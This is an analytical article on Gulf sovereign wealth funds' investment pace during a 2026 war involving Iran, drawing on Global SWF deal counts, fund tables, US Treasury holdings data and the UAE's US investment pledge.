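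The three writers disagree less about money than their conclusions suggest. Farsakh warned that capital "slows or redirects" when governments begin to doubt a partnership, but he also thought a change of policy was unlikely to redirect the Gulf's technology investment. Ma and Soliman would agree that this was unlikely. The later funding rounds and the new buildings in Abu Dhabi fit all three accounts, so they are not evidence for one writer's view of the political bargain over the others'.

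Any change in the bargain between Gulf governments and the United States would have to show in its terms. Gulf governments might demand a say in how American companies use their local data centres for military work, or ask Washington to defend those sites. They might also buy more technology from China, but Ambassador Otaiba ruled that out at a conference in Washington in early May, saying "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying".

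The UAE also has less freedom to diversify than Farsakh's argument requires. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's US data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. If it broke either promise, it could lose access to the chips it needs for its own campus.

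## What the funds invested after March

Global SWF, Diego López's consultancy, counted the funds' deals and found no overall slowdown, although Qatar's fund invested less than usual. The funds will probably not publish their own figures for 2026 until spring 2027, since Mubadala released its 2025 total only in April 2026. Until then, Global SWF's count is the best check on the March statements.

### Four overlapping totals

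| Period | Invested | Funds covered |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | almost $25 billion | PIF, Mubadala, QIA |
| March to May 2026 | almost $26 billion | PIF, Mubadala, QIA, ADIA, L'imad |
| January to June 2026 | $53.9 billion in 108 deals | Gulf sovereign funds as a group |
| All of 2026 (October forecast) | $136 billion | Gulf sovereign funds as a group |

These totals cannot be added together because March falls in both of the first two periods and the half-year includes them both. Only the March to May total covers war months alone. In those months the five funds invested faster than their average over the five years before the war, and Global SWF concluded that they "have shown no sign of slowdown (yet)", as The National reported in June.

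A comparison with 2025 is less clear because it depends on one large deal. The seven largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion that year, according to Global SWF (2026), or almost $30 billion a quarter. The seven were PIF, Mubadala, QIA, ADIA, KIA, the Investment Corporation of Dubai (ICD) and ADQ, which L'imad has since absorbed. Their total included $28.8 billion for PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF Tops List of Sovereign Funds Worldwide in 2025*. Without that deal, they averaged less than $23 billion a quarter. The $26 billion that five of them invested during the war is less than the 2025 average with the deal, but more than the average without it.

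The half-year figure also shows no drop in the spring. The five funds invested $26 billion from March to May, or about $8.7 billion a month. Subtracting that from the half-year total of $53.9 billion leaves about $28 billion for January, February and June, plus anything other funds invested in the spring. Investment in those other three months therefore averaged at most $9.3 billion a month.

Global SWF (2026) called the $53.9 billion "a historical record". It can only be a record for the first half of a year, because the funds invested $119 billion in 2025, and so at least $59.5 billion in one half of that year.

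The newest figure is from *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026), which reported on 5 October that Global SWF expected $136 billion by the end of the year. Martin wrote that this would make 2026 the second-busiest year on record, but $136 billion is more than the supposed record of $119 billion. Global SWF may have revised its older figures or changed the group of funds. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* gave $126 billion for the same seven funds in 2025, which is also below the forecast.

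To reach $136 billion, the funds would have to invest $82 billion in the second half of 2026, 52 percent more than in the first. The Paramount takeover may explain much of the increase. PIF agreed in April to put roughly $10 billion into it, but Global SWF recorded only $2.43 billion of PIF investment in developed markets from March to May, so it had evidently not yet counted the deal. If all $24 billion of Gulf money for Paramount falls in the second half, other deals would need to total only $58 billion, about 8 percent more than the first-half total.

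### Pace by fund

The National published Global SWF's figures for each of the five funds from the start of the war to the end of May, in billions of dollars:

| Fund | Developed markets | Emerging markets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 2.43 | 6.10 | 8.53 |
| Mubadala | 5.60 | 0.33 | 5.93 |
| ADIA | 1.58 | 3.32 | 4.90 |
| QIA | 3.39 | 0.06 | 3.45 |
| L'imad | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.57 |
| All five | 14.42 | 10.96 | 25.38 |

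PIF invested the most because of its $6 billion deal for the games maker Moonton. Even so, it invested more in these three months than the $7.4 billion it invested in all of 2025, excluding the Electronic Arts deal. This fits what the unnamed Saudi source said in March, that PIF was not expected to revise its long-term plans because of the war.

It fits only for foreign deals. Global SWF classes Saudi Arabia as an emerging market, and Moonton accounts for nearly all of PIF's $6.1 billion in such markets. The count therefore seems to leave out almost everything PIF spent at home, where it holds most of its assets, so even a large change in PIF's construction budget would not affect the figure in the table.

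The three Abu Dhabi funds together invested $13.4 billion, more than half of the total. Mubadala had invested $15.2 billion by the end of June, more than any other state investor in the world, and $26.2 billion by early October. It therefore invested about $11 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of $7.6 billion in the first two. At its average nine-month rate, it would invest about $35 billion in 2026, slightly more than the $33.7 billion that Global SWF counted for 2025.

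These figures are consistent with the UAE's statement that its investment plans had not changed. They don't show that the UAE was not part of the review, because the review could have ended without any cuts.

QIA was the only one of the five funds whose investment slowed. It invested about $2 billion less per quarter after 1 March than its earlier average, according to Hancock. Qatar had good reason to be careful, since its LNG exports fell from around 20 million tons a quarter in 2025 to less than 2 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

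But whether QIA slowed down depends on the baseline. It invested $3.45 billion in the first three months of the war, more than its average of about $2.5 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2025, when it invested $7.6 billion in total (The National, 2025). One more $2 billion deal would also have brought it up to its longer-term average. So the slower pace is modest evidence that Qatar was holding back, and there is no March statement from Doha to compare it with.

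Kuwait's position can't be tested this way because KIA is missing from both counts that name their funds, and the half-year total does not separate its deals from other funds' deals.

### Where the money went

Almost half of the $53.9 billion went to the United States and 17 percent to China, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). Britain came third. The American share, worth about $27 billion, included investments in the funding rounds of the AI developers Anthropic and xAI.

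The American share of the funds' investment was lower than in 2025, mainly because the 2025 figure included the Electronic Arts deal. The seven largest funds put $70 billion into the United States that year, 59 percent of their total, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* (2026). Without the deal, the American share in 2025 was about 46 percent, much the same as in the first half of 2026.

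China's share may be just as temporary. Seventeen percent of $53.9 billion is about $9.2 billion, and the Moonton deal alone could account for $6 billion of that. Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reported that the deal had pushed investment in emerging markets above investment in developed ones from March to May, but the fund figures add up to $14.4 billion for developed markets and $11 billion for emerging ones. Only PIF and ADIA put more into emerging markets than developed ones.

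Mubadala and QIA put almost all of their wartime money into developed markets. None of this suggests that the Gulf states were punishing Washington for the war, or that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were secretly leaving the American market.

### What a deal count leaves out

Global SWF records individual transactions and adds up what the funds put into them. The average Gulf deal in the first half of 2026 was worth $500 million, so one very large deal can substantially change a quarter's total.

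Global SWF's totals also depend on the date it assigns to each deal. It counted PIF's purchase of Electronic Arts in 2025, when PIF signed the agreement, rather than in August 2026, when PIF completed it. Had it used the completion date, the total for 2025 would have been $90 billion and the forecast for 2026 about $165 billion, and investment would appear to rise sharply during the war. The figure for the first half of 2026 also includes deals from before the war, such as xAI's January funding round.

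A count of purchases also omits sales. EnterpriseAM's *SWFs are keeping busy* reported in March that Mubadala had sold an AI cooling business for 17 times what it paid. Such sales are normal, but leaving them out can overstate how much new money a fund is investing. If a fund buys $5 billion of assets and sells $6 billion, it has taken $1 billion out of the market, but a tracker of purchases adds $5 billion to its total. Global SWF noted in January that state investors were selling more, often to groups that included other state investors. If one Gulf fund sells a company to another, the region's total purchases rise although the Gulf as a whole has invested nothing new. A fund that sells shares on the stock market may leave no public trace.

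Government withdrawals from the funds are even harder to see. ADIA's deals over three months totaled $4.9 billion, less than half a percent of its $1.1 trillion in assets. Abu Dhabi could have withdrawn several times the value of those deals for its budget while ADIA kept buying companies at its usual rate. Kuwait's government has been able to borrow from its savings since September, and any such loans would not appear in a deal count either.

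Any delays would become visible only later. Karen Young, a scholar at Columbia University, expected the funds to "take longer to make allocation decisions" while defence and reconstruction took priority, according to Semafor. If a fund takes nine months over a decision instead of three, the missing deal leaves a gap two quarters later, and outsiders can't tell a delayed deal from one the fund never considered.

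What the funds would have invested without a war is the hardest figure to estimate. Their spending grew by 43 percent in 2025. Another year of such growth would have brought it to about $170 billion in 2026, $34 billion more than the forecast of $136 billion. If spending would have stayed flat without the war, the forecast is $17 billion above that level.

State-owned investors worldwide, including large Canadian pension funds and Singapore's funds, put $143.6 billion into deals in the first half of 2026, and the Gulf's share was 38 percent. In 2025 it was 43 percent, or 36 percent without the Electronic Arts deal. Iran was not attacking Canada or Singapore, so if the war had sharply reduced Gulf investment, the Gulf's share should have fallen below 36 percent, but it stayed above that level. The comparison is rough, because two of the six months came before the war and higher oil prices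 may have helped Abu Dhabi.

Other dealmakers in the region slowed down. EY (2026) counted $46.7 billion of mergers and acquisitions by private companies and state funds in the Middle East and North Africa in the first half of the year, 21 percent less than a year earlier. May and June accounted for 79 percent of the second quarter's value, which suggests that many buyers waited until the fighting eased, though the sovereign funds apparently felt less need to do so.

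Trackers and funds disagree about investment totals even without a war. Mubadala reported investing nearly $40 billion in 2025, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala soars after dealmaking spree* (2026). That is about $6 billion more than Global SWF found, a difference three times the size of QIA's quarterly slowdown.

### US Treasury data

Unlike deal counts, the monthly US figures on foreign holdings of American securities can show a net reduction. But they combine the holdings of a country's sovereign wealth fund with those of its central bank, which usually holds the Treasury bonds. Patterson adds that some Gulf money is hard to trace because it goes through intermediaries.

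The holdings also change a lot in peacetime. Saudi Arabia's Treasury holdings fell by $14.8 billion in January 2026, before the war, and rose by $25.7 billion in February, according to FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Long-Term and Short-Term Treasury Securities* (2026). The March fall that attracted attention was smaller than either change, at $10.8 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, UAE cut US Treasury holdings in March* (2026).

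FRED's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of All U.S. Long-Term Securities* (2026) is a broader series covering all long-term American securities that Saudi investors hold, but it reports them at market value. If PIF sold a tenth of its American shares while the rest rose in price by a ninth, the total value of its holdings would not change.

The Treasury figures are more useful as a warning sign. A government that urgently needed dollars would probably sell Treasury bonds first, so a steep fall over several months would be a reason to suspect wider sales. The Saudi and Emirati figures through May show no such fall. The UAE's March holdings were still 63 percent higher than two years earlier, according to Semafor.

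### Checking the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge

The UAE's pledge to invest in the United States comes to $140 billion a year. That is more than the $119 billion the seven largest Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025, and twice what they invested in the United States that year.

The UAE's own funds invested much less. Subtracting PIF's $36.2 billion and at least $7.6 billion for QIA leaves no more than about $75 billion for the four Emirati funds and KIA together. Even if the Emirati funds had invested that entire amount, all of it in the United States, they would have covered only 54 percent of one year's share of the pledge.

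UAE officials said in June that the country was ahead of schedule on its pledge, although it appears far behind by Global SWF's count. The difference may be that the pledge includes many things Global SWF does not count. Saudi Arabia's pledge included arms purchases, and the UAE's might include aircraft, chips or other American goods. It might also include investments by companies outside the sovereign funds. In March, for example, companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy Traverse Midstream Partners, an Oklahoma pipeline business, for $2.25 billion.

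Suppose that in one year Emirati funds invest $30 billion in the United States and other Emirati companies invest $20 billion. Airlines order $40 billion of American aircraft, and data centre operators buy $25 billion of American chips. American partners put another $25 billion into joint projects, and the UAE counts this money too because its investment made the projects possible. These invented figures total $140 billion, so the UAE could announce that it was on schedule, while a tracker of sovereign fund deals would record only $30 billion.

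Including partners' money can make an especially large difference to the total. S&P Global's *Sovereign wealth fund private market deals soar, pension fund activity slows* (2026) adds up the full value of deals that sovereign funds back. By that method, the Electronic Arts deal counts as $55 billion, while Global SWF counts only PIF's $28.8 billion. In May, L'imad announced a $30 billion venture with BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and Singapore's Temasek, according to Hancock, but Global SWF credited L'imad with less than $3 billion of investments from March through May.

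A high deal count would not verify the pledge, because some of those investments would have happened without it. Outsiders would need a list of the investments the UAE counts toward it, with dates and amounts, and a record of what the UAE had planned before May 2025. The UAE has published neither. Global SWF's figures can therefore support the claim that Emirati funds are still investing in the United States, but they can't establish that the UAE is keeping its promise.

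### López's warning

In April López told Semafor that the pace of overseas investment would probably slow if the war dragged on. A ceasefire had just begun, so he could still hope for a short war. But the war did drag on, and by December it was in its tenth month.

The slowdown López predicted had not appeared in total investment by October. His own firm, Global SWF, reported a record first half and forecast an even busier second half, so there is no reason to suspect that it chose its figures to support his prediction. QIA's slower investment early in the war fits the prediction best. López had also thought that ADIA might cut back on private investments to support the government's budget, but Global SWF found that ADIA kept up its pace.

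He was more accurate about an exception he allowed for. He said some funds might use the crisis to look for bargains, as PIF had done during the Covid pandemic, and he thought Mubadala was well placed to do the same. Mubadala then became the busiest state investor in the world. It is less certain that it was buying bargains, because AI companies were selling shares at rapidly rising prices.

His main warning may still prove right. The deals that lifted the spring figures were largely negotiated before the war, and the collapse of the ceasefire in July would have affected talks due to produce deals in late 2026 or early 2027. Martin forecast the $136 billion with almost three months of the year left. If the Gulf funds became more cautious over the summer, the change would most likely appear in Global SWF's counts for the first half of 2027.
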